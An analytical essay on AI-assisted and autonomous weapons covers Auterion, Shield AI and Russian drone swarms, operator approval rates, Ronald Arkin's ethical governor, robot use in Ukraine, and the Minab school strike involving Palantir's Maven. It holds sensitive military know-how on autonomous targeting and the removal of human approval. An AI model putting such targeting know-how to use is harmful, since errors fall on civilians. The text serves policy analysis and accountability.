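In a demonstration by the American company Auterion, the drones took control at the point where the Ukrainian cargo operator takes it back. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report from August, describes five small drones that took off from a farm in Maryland and flew in a V toward a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and selected a different patch of the tank's image for each drone. He then lifted a safety cover and pressed a single button. The drones, which carried chalk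 instead of explosives, flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each following its own patch, and hit the tank one after another.

In this attack the operator chose the target, gave each drone its point of impact and ordered the strike. The drones only had to keep track of the tank, even if it moved. Some guided missiles work similarly. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, the last 200 metres would take ten seconds, which leaves the operator little time to reconsider. Soldiers benefit because jamming during those seconds no longer saves the tank.

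Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, said that drones with its technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. In hundreds of strikes, the software also helped identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on this. The Auterion drones in Ukraine attack individually, so these strikes are evidence about guidance and recognition, not swarms. In Auterion's first swarm strike with live explosives, the drones destroyed three inflatable tanks on a National Guard base in Florida.

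Meier also said that a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing a strike, but that the technology can already do the whole job without a human. He considers the choice between the two a political decision that his company should not take part in. This position is coherent for a supplier, but it makes the safeguard a setting or procedure that the customer can change, perhaps during a war.

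### The white pickup trucks

The Florida strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition among 27 selected companies. In a trial in June 2026, the drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some of them proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickup trucks outside the area of the operation, and the human commanders refused.

A defence official thought the drones had reverted to earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. If so, their recognition software had learned from examples, which differs from the reinforcement learning that produced AlphaStar. Such software usually learns from pictures that people have labelled, and it can fail when a harmless object looks like a labelled target. This is another kind of sim-to-real gap, because the trucks looked familiar but were no longer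 targets.

The error was also partly avoidable. A programmed boundary could have excluded the pickups based on their location, however the recognition software classified them, much as the German team's masks kept its agent on the assigned road. The boundary would require accurate positions, which are harder to get without satellites, and it would not protect a civilian truck inside the area.

The commanders' refusal is the best evidence in these trials for keeping a person involved in the decision. InternetUA doesn't report how many proposals the commanders received or how long they had to consider them, so we can't tell how well they would have done in a large, fast attack. The official described their role as "on the loop", because the software could find and attack a target autonomously while a commander confirmed its selection. If the attack can't go ahead without that confirmation,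 most people would say the commander is "in the loop". A buyer would need to know whether the software requires the confirmation.

### When people choose only the area

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports that a single Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn. This division of labour would also suit a swarm, because a person can define an area once for any number of drones, whereas picking points on a tank takes longer with every drone added.

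Shield AI, another American company, demonstrated its Hivemind software in Oklahoma. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports that the software coordinated two very different types of aircraft. A V-BAT, which can circle for hours, relayed radio signals for faster Hornet strike drones. The drones started with a general plan, and during the flight the software recalculated their routes and reassigned targets among them without human help.

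The company's account doesn't specify where the targets came from. The V-BAT also relayed updated tasks and coordinates, and if a person on the ground supplied these, the software was distributing targets, which is much easier than finding them. The report also doesn't mention any strike. Using the V-BAT as a relay is a sensible way to counter jamming from the ground, but if the enemy shoots it down, the strike drones lose their link and have to rely on their onboard systems. A swarm as Kupriienko defines it would not have this weakness.

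Russia may already have gone further in combat. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone, and continues to develop it despite resulting civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of running recognition and decision software, but no components for an operator's control link. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings, which jammers cannot block.

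The missing control link is the strongest part of this evidence, because examiners can check the hardware for one. Without a link, nobody can approve an attack or stop one after launch. Independent choice of targets is harder to prove, because observers must infer it from the drone's behaviour. A drone that flies to a programmed place and hits the first truck it finds may look much the same as one that compares several targets. Nothing in the evidence connects the visual markings with the methods that researchers tested in StarCraft.

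Developers on the Ukrainian side conclude that they must achieve full autonomy too. One of them, quoted by Malay Mail (2026), compared concentrating on swarms to obsessing over the italics button in Microsoft Word. His company wanted "massively scalable full autonomy", from navigation to the attack itself, and he asked his listeners to imagine that Russia got it first. Jamming is a practical reason to want autonomy, because a drone that needs a person's approval is useless when the approval can't reach it. But the Russian V2U also shows the risk of removing the operator before a drone can recognise targets well enough.

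The systems with the fullest descriptions divide the work as follows.

| System | Navigation | Division of tasks | Choice of target | Decision to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo groups | Software, then the operator for the final minutes | Software plans a route for each drone | Operator chooses the destination | None, as the drones carry supplies |
| Swarmer, usual attack | Drones | Software picks the bomber and the moment | Operator sets the zone; accounts differ on the rest | Operator, perhaps in advance |
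| Auterion's tank demonstration | Operator leads the group; drones fly the last 200 metres | Operator gives each drone a point | Operator | Operator, with one button for all five |
| Shield AI in Oklahoma | Software | Software reassigns targets | Unclear | No strike described |
| Russia's V2U | Drone | Drones seem to use visual markings | Drone, as far as observers can tell | Drone |

Image recognition is the only function here that almost certainly depends on machine learning. It is unclear from the accounts whether engineers programmed the division of tasks, trained it or combined the two. These systems show much more evidence of the idea of directing many units from one screen than of AlphaStar's training method, and no sign of a trained game agent.

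### The American programmes and China

The Pentagon is now trying to buy software that applies that idea to all its unmanned vehicles. In January 2026 it launched a challenge for companies, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes software that should let one operator assign tasks to a mixed fleet, manage it and understand what it is doing, whichever company built the vehicles. DARPA's experiment with 130 robots had a similar aim, but AVO is supposed to produce a market-ready product.

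Officials expect AVO to reduce the operator's workload. As of November 2026, they had not published the results of the challenge. The number of vehicles per operator will be the easiest result to advertise, but it could mislead, because one person can supervise a hundred drones flying home and may struggle with five that have each found a possible target. More useful results would include how long operators took to notice a faulty drone and how many bad proposals they approved.

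In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to speed up such purchases. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will combine procurement with operations so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt weapons together. Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt, more than the need for any one type of drone. Faster adaptation would also help with the retraining that learned policies need.

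The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January for nominating the command's leader and a date of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. A new unified command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, which is a separate matter from how many attacks one operator should be allowed to approve.

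*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns against waiting for a fully autonomous swarm, which a Ukrainian specialist described to its author as "the holy grail". It suggests that a benefit could come sooner from drones that share one operator but react to some threats themselves, for example by changing route or returning when they meet jamming. This would reduce the demands on the operator's attention without giving the software any role in choosing whom to attack.

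China's swarms are harder to assess because much of the public evidence comes from demonstrations by state-owned companies. China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and a 2020 video from one of its institutes showed a truck launching drones from a bank of tubes. These demonstrations show that China can launch many drones and fly them as a group, but not how far the drones followed preplanned routes, whether they could reorganise under jamming, or who would choose their targets. Chinese swarms have no public combat record comparable to Swarmer's, so the number of drones flown is a poor basis for ranking the two countries' technology.

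### Six seconds for each attack

Suppose one operator supervises 40 drones, and in two minutes the drones propose 20 attacks. The operator has an average of six seconds per proposal to find the target on the screen, identify it, look for civilians nearby and approve or refuse the attack. That leaves no time to check the drones that haven't proposed anything, one of which may be drifting off course.

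If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator can complete four in two minutes. The drones are making ten proposals a minute and the operator is dealing with two, so the backlog grows by eight a minute. The number of operators required is the rate of proposals multiplied by the time for each check:

10 per minute × 0.5 minutes = 5 operators

Even five operators would fall behind when several proposals arrived at once. The army can add operators, which undoes much of the reduction in staff, or it can change what the operator approves.

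The commander can limit the drones to as many attacks as the operator can check properly. Suppose one proposed attack in 20 is wrong, and the operator catches half of the wrong ones with a six-second look and nine in ten with a 30-second check. In two minutes, the operator could look at 20 proposals for six seconds each and approve an average of 0.5 mistaken attacks, or check four for 30 seconds each and approve an average of 0.02. With the longer checks, the army would carry out about a fifth as many attacks and make one twenty-fifth as many mistakes.

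Whether this is a good exchange depends on the battle. Drones use up their batteries while they wait, and a missile launcher may fire and leave in that time. Ukraine's cargo crews can avoid the queue because their drones take off one after another and need manual control only at the end of each flight. An attacking force often wants its drones to arrive together because they are then harder to shoot down.

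**Approval in batches.** The operator can look at several targets together and approve them with one press. If each proposal has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that a batch of five contains at least one wrong target is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

For all 20 at once it is about 64%. Raising recognition accuracy to 99% would reduce that to 18%. This is a serious argument for improving the machine instead of adding more hurried people, especially as people tend to trust a system that is usually right.

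The white pickups suggest that the errors won't be independent, since drones with the same recognition software may make the same mistake about every white truck in a car park. Errors would then occur in fewer batches, but a single batch could contain many. An operator might notice such a pattern more easily than one odd target if the screen groups similar vehicles. Auterion's operator also pressed one button for five drones, but all five were attacking one tank that he had examined himself, so batching them added little risk.

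The operator can also **approve an area in advance**, using the two minutes before the drones arrive to study it and decide which kinds of target they may attack there. This avoids the queue and still works when jamming cuts the link. It suits a stretch of front line that civilians have left, and an operator there might decide better calmly beforehand than in six seconds during the fight.

The approval becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose that a civilian vehicle enters the area once every two hours on average, at unpredictable times, and that the approval lasts 20 minutes. The chance that at least one enters during that period is

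1 − e^(−20/120) ≈ 15%

A five-minute approval reduces it to 4%. On a road where a civilian car passes every minute, even five minutes would be far too long, and civilians' safety would depend on how well the drones could tell cars from military vehicles. A soldier who surrenders inside the area is a harder problem, because he was a legitimate target when the operator gave the approval.

Defence against other drones is an easier case. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* describes a plan to let one person manage several interceptors, with people still controlling the choice of targets. A Shahed has nobody on board and may be minutes from a city, so hesitation can kill more people than a mistaken interception. The operator would still have to keep friendly aircraft out of the approved area and consider where the wreckage might fall.

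## Ronald Arkin's case that machines could reduce casualties

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin based his argument for autonomous weapons on how soldiers behave, whereas the Ukrainian developers base theirs on jamming and speed. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army paid for part of his research. He doesn't expect an autonomous weapon ever to behave perfectly, but he is convinced that it could obey the laws of war better than people do, and that fewer civilians would then die.

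Arkin's first reason is that a robot doesn't need to defend itself. Suppose a man at a checkpoint reaches under his coat. A soldier who waits to see what he takes out may die, but a robot can wait because the worst outcome is a broken machine. Robots also feel no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin expects them to have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. Robots working beside soldiers might also record abuses, which might make the soldiers behave better, though unarmed cameras could have the same effect.

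In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin blames this partly on "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He writes that robots need not have this weakness. But software can make a similar mistake, as the drones in Florida may have done with the white pickup trucks.

### What American troops said about their own conduct

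Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office conducted in Iraq in 2006. In it, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered questions anonymously. About 10% said that they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. On other questions the two services differed:

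| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. When the Pentagon published the survey results, an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* praised the troops' leaders because those who had thoughts of mistreating noncombatants "did not act on them". The official's claim can't be right if, as the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported from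 the same survey, a tenth of the troops said they had mistreated people or property.

The survey is good evidence that anger is associated with abuse, and robots don't get angry. It is weaker evidence that robots would reduce civilian deaths, because the 10% figure covers kicks and broken property, and the survey didn't compare soldiers with machines. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures count witnesses and murderers together, so we can't tell from them how many men killed civilians.

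Commanders sometimes have civilians killed deliberately. Arkin lists ethnic cleansing, punishment and military advantage among the motives, and he writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a robot can carry out such an order without sharing the motive, and soldiers have sometimes refused to.

Arkin also counts reluctance to fight as a human failing. Of 400 American soldiers from the Second World War who were interviewed, only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed this figure, but if it is even roughly right, a machine that fires whenever it has permission could kill many people whom soldiers would have spared.

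### How the ethical governor would work

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a later essay, describes his laboratory's work as "baby-steps" toward a robot that obeys the laws of war. Its central component is the ethical governor, which takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the robot's weapons and the program that controls them. When that program proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

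1. It checks how certain the robot is about the target. If λ is the certainty and τ is the minimum that people set before the mission, the attack can proceed only if λ ≥ τ.
2. It checks every prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals or the limits of the mission area. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if shooting would be legal.
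4. It compares weapons and release points to find the combination that does the least harm to civilians and buildings while still destroying the target. If the harm is too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

If a target surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot should treat them as a noncombatant and call friendly troops to take them prisoner. After blocking an attack, the governor sends the operator the rule it applied.

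Unlike TigerClaw's score, this design takes civilians into account. Its prohibitions work like the German agent's masks, so no military gain can override them.

The laboratory tested a prototype in simulation. In one mission, an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the approved zone, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery is cultural property. In another, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the strike.

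The decision about the taxi followed from a table in which the researchers had set how much damage they would accept for each of five levels of military importance. It was not a malfunction, since the laws of war permit some incidental harm to civilians. The table's values were hypothetical, and in a real war somebody would have to choose them.

The funeral example shows that the governor's protection depends on labels. The rule protected the cemetery and not the mourners, so it would not have helped if the soldiers had gathered at a grave missing from the map. The prototype also assumed that a robot's sensors could distinguish combatants from civilians and measure their own uncertainty correctly. Arkin lists this among the unsolved problems, along with recognising people who are out of the fight. The governor's strictness also depends on the army that owns it. Changing the stored laws of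 war requires special two-key permission, but the design allows operators to override constraints.

### The lives of one's own soldiers

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) cited a brigade spokesperson who said this was Ukraine's first ground attack by robots alone. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which draws on interviews with officers, reports that the brigade rehearsed three times and then launched about 30 drones, including ground vehicles with machine guns or explosives and large copters that dropped munitions. The attack took one or two hours. Russian drones tried to hit the attackers and failed. One ground vehicle got stuck in the mud,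 but the Ukrainians later recovered it.

Fewer than 100 people took part, or roughly three for every drone, so the benefit was that people stayed away from the trench, not that fewer were needed. Every drone had its own pilot, and the brigade used no swarm software. Lyptsi is therefore evidence for remote control, but it does not show whether a machine would make better decisions about whom to shoot. The assault was only part of the operation, and infantry moved in straight afterwards to secure the position.

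Ukraine has often attacked with machines instead of infantry. Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in April that drones and ground robots had captured a position without infantry, and that its defenders had surrendered. Agence France-Presse's *Ukraine robot combat unit says it launched over 100 attacks* quotes a source in one company that specialises in such machines. Some attacks fail. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the 28-robot assault. This failure may be better evidence than the successes that robots save Ukrainian soldiers' lives, since infantry would probably have suffered heavily in a failed attack of that size.

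Holding ground is harder. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes a ground robot, armed with a heavy machine gun, that defended an intersection for 45 days while drones passed targets to its remote operator. But most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions four out of five robots never reach their destination. The institute concludes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold positions.

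Robots may save more lives by carrying supplies and wounded soldiers. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives official figures of 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Zelenskyy said in April that 22,000 robot missions meant that lives "were saved more than 22,000 times", according to 404 Media. This counts every trip as a death prevented. If a soldier would have died on one trip in 100, the robots still saved 220 lives. Even that assumes a soldier would otherwise have made every trip. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, found that frontline units often had only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, so some robots were probably doing work that nobody else was available to do.

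The boldest claim is about Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Donetsk region that ended in October 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops achieved historic 10-to-1 casualty ratio in Vivaldi push* (2026) reports a veteran's statement on the radio that the attackers had a tenth as many casualties as the Russian defenders. Attackers usually fare worse than that against an entrenched enemy. But the figure comes from one veteran, and it compares Ukrainian casualties with Russian ones. A comparison with a similar attack without robots would be more useful.

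Robots were also only part of the operation. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) stresses the role of both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. People were still in great danger. One soldier told Terajima (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas*, that he had crossed a mined field and a river under threat from Russian artillery before drones began hunting him. Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

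Taken together, the Ukrainian reports make it very likely that robots save some of their own side's soldiers, as the simulated losses in TigerClaw also suggested. The reports don't provide enough evidence to estimate the percentage saved.

### Civilian deaths in each operation

None of these Ukrainian accounts from 2025 and 2026 gives civilian death counts for similar attacks by robots and by soldiers, so they can't support a fair comparison. Nearly all the robots they describe also had human operators, so even a good count would be weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

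A raw count of civilian deaths could easily mislead, because commanders choose where to send machines. Suppose soldiers carry out 90 attacks in towns and 10 in empty fields, while robots carry out 10 in towns and 90 in fields. If every attack in a town kills one civilian and attacks in fields kill none, the soldiers kill 90 civilians and the robots kill 10, even though the robots are no safer than soldiers in the same place.

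The main objection to Arkin's prediction is that recognising a civilian is much harder than hitting a target, and the difficulty varies from place to place. Suppose software correctly labels 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. On a stretch of front where 990 of every 1,000 people are combatants, it labels about 941 people as combatants, and on average fewer than one of them is a civilian. In a town where only 100 of every 1,000 people are combatants, it labels 140 as combatants, and 45 of those, or about a third of the people it would target, are civilians.

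Arkin responds that robots should first be used alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states. He did not propose them as a quick solution for the counterinsurgency campaigns that were typical when he wrote. He also argues that a robot that cannot identify a target clearly can move closer and look again, because the risk of its being shot is acceptable. Both replies are sensible. Limiting robots to those situations would avoid most of the errors in the example, but would also keep them away from the places where civilians most need protection.

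Looking again doesn't always help. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguishes the problem of machine perception from that of understanding context, and criticises the idea that "ethical robots" or human oversight would avoid either problem. For example, a better camera shows a farmer's rifle more clearly, but not whether he means to shoot soldiers or wolves.

Soldiers can surrender to a machine, at least when a person is controlling it. Three Russian soldiers gave themselves up to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute. Ukraine has also run a programme, "I Want to Live", that used flying drones to help Russians surrender, as 404 Media reports. A remote pilot can wait without risking death, which is the main advantage Arkin claims for an autonomous robot, and the pilot also knows what raised hands mean. An army can therefore get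 much of the benefit he describes by taking the soldier out of danger while still having a person decide whether to fire.

An enemy can jam a remotely controlled drone, and its pilot can still be angry or careless. Arkin points to abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones with human operators, and he worries that killing from a distance makes it easier to forget that the targets are people. These problems are reasons to test whether a governor could help by blocking some of a human pilot's attacks, which would be less risky than letting the governor work alone.

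Arkin wrote that robots able to outperform soldiers would come "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. He also thought there might be a moral duty to use such robots if they saved civilians.

### When safer wars add up to more deaths

A weapon can reduce the deaths in each war and still increase the total, if it makes wars more common:

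total deaths = number of wars × average deaths per war

If robots cut the deaths in each war by 40% but governments, expecting fewer losses, fight 80% more wars, total deaths rise by 8%, since 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. In general, if deaths per war fall by a fraction r, total deaths rise when the number of wars grows by more than r/(1 − r), which is about 67% for a 40% reduction.

A 40% reduction would be hard to achieve by protecting only one side's soldiers. A war might kill 1,000 soldiers from one army, 3,000 enemy soldiers and 2,000 civilians. If the first army used robots that prevented 90% of its own deaths and changed nothing else, they would save 900 of those 6,000 people, or 15%. An 18% increase in the number of wars would cancel that out.

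The robots might also shift some of the danger to the other side's civilians. An army that wants to avoid losses may shell an apartment building from a distance instead of sending soldiers in to find a sniper. Arkin thinks robots could instead take risks on behalf of civilians. A commander could send in a ground robot costing $10,000 to $30,000 to spare the neighbours. The outcome depends on the commander's orders and on how many robots the army is willing to lose to protect those civilians. The army's own civilians may also face more danger, because an enemy who can't reach its soldiers has more reason to attack the factories that make the robots.

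Arkin lists a lower threshold for going to war among the objections to his proposal, and refers readers to an earlier book for his answer. One possible answer is that body armour and field hospitals also reduce casualties for the side that has them, and few people would give those up to make war less likely. Robots could also prevent some wars by helping a small country defend itself, because a larger neighbour may decide that an invasion isn't worth the losses.

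Historical cases suggest that lowering the risk to a country's own forces can make it easier to start a conflict, but also easier to avoid escalating one. In 1999, President Bill Clinton said at the start of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and NATO lost nobody to enemy fire in 78 days of bombing. The low risk probably made the campaign easier to begin, though NATO might have acted anyway. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died.

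Senior officers half expected the Russians to wipe out the robots early in the Lyptsi mission but went ahead anyway, The Counteroffensive reports. They would have had much more trouble justifying those odds for a platoon of infantry. This is a reason to expect commanders already at war to attack more often when they risk only machines. It doesn't show how many more wars a government would choose to start, because the brigade was defending its own country.

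## The Minab school strike: who answers for a machine-assisted attack

Arkin expected machines to spare civilians by judging more calmly than frightened soldiers do. Armies also use AI more modestly, to help people choose targets faster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile attack killed about 120 children at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American forces were selecting targets that day with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. O'Connor (2026) reports in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

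### What investigators have established

The fullest public account of the attack comes from a fact-finding mission of independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on the campaigning news site YAC News, says the mission interviewed 73 people for its September report and studied satellite images, videos and the munitions. The mission concluded that a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hit the school's lower floor between 10:30 and 11:30 on a school-day morning, and that a second munition shortly afterwards hit the upper storey, where children had fled. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next door.

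The mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from the base. This doesn't mean that anyone intended to kill children, because the planners may have been wrong about what the building was. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press article in Gulf News, reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" for accusing the United States of the war crime of attacking indiscriminately. That charge allows for such a mistake and is different from deliberately attacking civilians. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal trial. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

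In March, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack, contrary to President Trump's claim. Defense Secretary Hegseth said only that the matter was under investigation and that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The death toll remains unsettled. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Gulf News, citing Iranian state media, gives a total of 168, while a CNN report in Egypt Independent cites the same media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died. Soon after the strike, the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, put the total at 175 or more.

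The Pentagon has published nothing about the causes. According to Egypt Independent, investigators sent their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Members of Congress demanded the report in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report was still secret on 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) presents outdated intelligence and reliance on AI as findings of the Pentagon's inquiry. They may well be, but the public knows of them only through officials who described an unpublished document to journalists.

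### An old record and an ignored warning

The officials' accounts are reasonably consistent, and public satellite images support the first part of them. The school stands less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and was once inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

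An American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The note never reached the people who needed it because the military's computer systems were not connected. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) gives a similar account, based on Bloomberg's reporting, in which some analysts had seen the changes but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times (2026) reported, so old records on the navy probably got less attention than those on missiles.

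The most serious allegation, which three sources made to CNN, is that in the weeks before the war senior officers ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the software for developing targets displayed such alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the sources believe this contributed directly to the attack. The press accounts don't make clear whether the officers dismissed a specific warning about this building or a general one attached to hundreds of records, a difference that would matter a great deal.

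A mistake like this can happen without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

### Maven recommends and people approve

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines data from many sources and supports decisions by identifying high-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons for them. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it fires nothing by itself. It is also not a game-playing agent like AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft partly through self-play. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven learned to fight that way. It has more in common with the screen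 of a strategy game. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike. Later reports described a larger role for the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the officials whom Chennamkulath cites spoke of heavy reliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, because software working as designed could have recommended the school if people had left it in the database as a naval facility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and if this is what happened, the company would be right in a narrow sense.

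The role of Claude, the language model Anthropic supplied for use in Maven, is just as unclear. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that it doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. This is likely, because the US military says that people always do, but he was giving an opinion, not testimony.

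Maven's logs could probably settle much of this. They should show who or what first proposed the building as a target, which record the proposal relied on, what warnings appeared, and what the approving officer opened before approving it.

The best argument for blaming AI is that it lets a staff prepare more strikes, and therefore make more mistakes. If one record in 100 is dangerously out of date, a staff that prepares 100 strikes a day will make one such mistake a day on average, and a staff that prepares 1,000 will make ten, even though each decision is as accurate as before. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The US military had also cut back the staff whose job was to challenge those assumptions.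 Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had drastically reduced a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

### From the database to the state

Several people and organisations contributed to the targeting, and criminal law sets a different test for each. The table applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, to all of them. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the treaty, so the court has no automatic power to try anyone for the Minab strike.

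| Participant | Possible failure | What a conviction would generally require |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Leaves a known change out of the database | Intent or knowledge for a war crime; neglect of duty under some military codes |
| Developer | Builds software that makes an old record look current | Help given for the purpose of enabling a crime |
| Analyst | Proposes a target without comparing recent images | The same as for the data supplier |
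| Commander | Approves the attack or waives re-verification | Intent or knowledge for the commander's own order; for subordinates' crimes, failure to act when the commander knew or should have known |
| State | Fails to take feasible precautions | No conviction, because states owe compensation and don't stand trial |

An honest mistake is usually a defence to the charge of deliberately attacking civilians. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital.

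The law of war also imposes duties that an army can break without anyone committing a crime. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and under a widely accepted rule they must presume that a school is civilian when in doubt. Human Rights Watch (2026) relies on the duty to take precautions when it argues that Minab was a violation and not a "blameless mistake". This argument is strong because the website, the wall and the 2019 note show that someone could have found the school with little effort.

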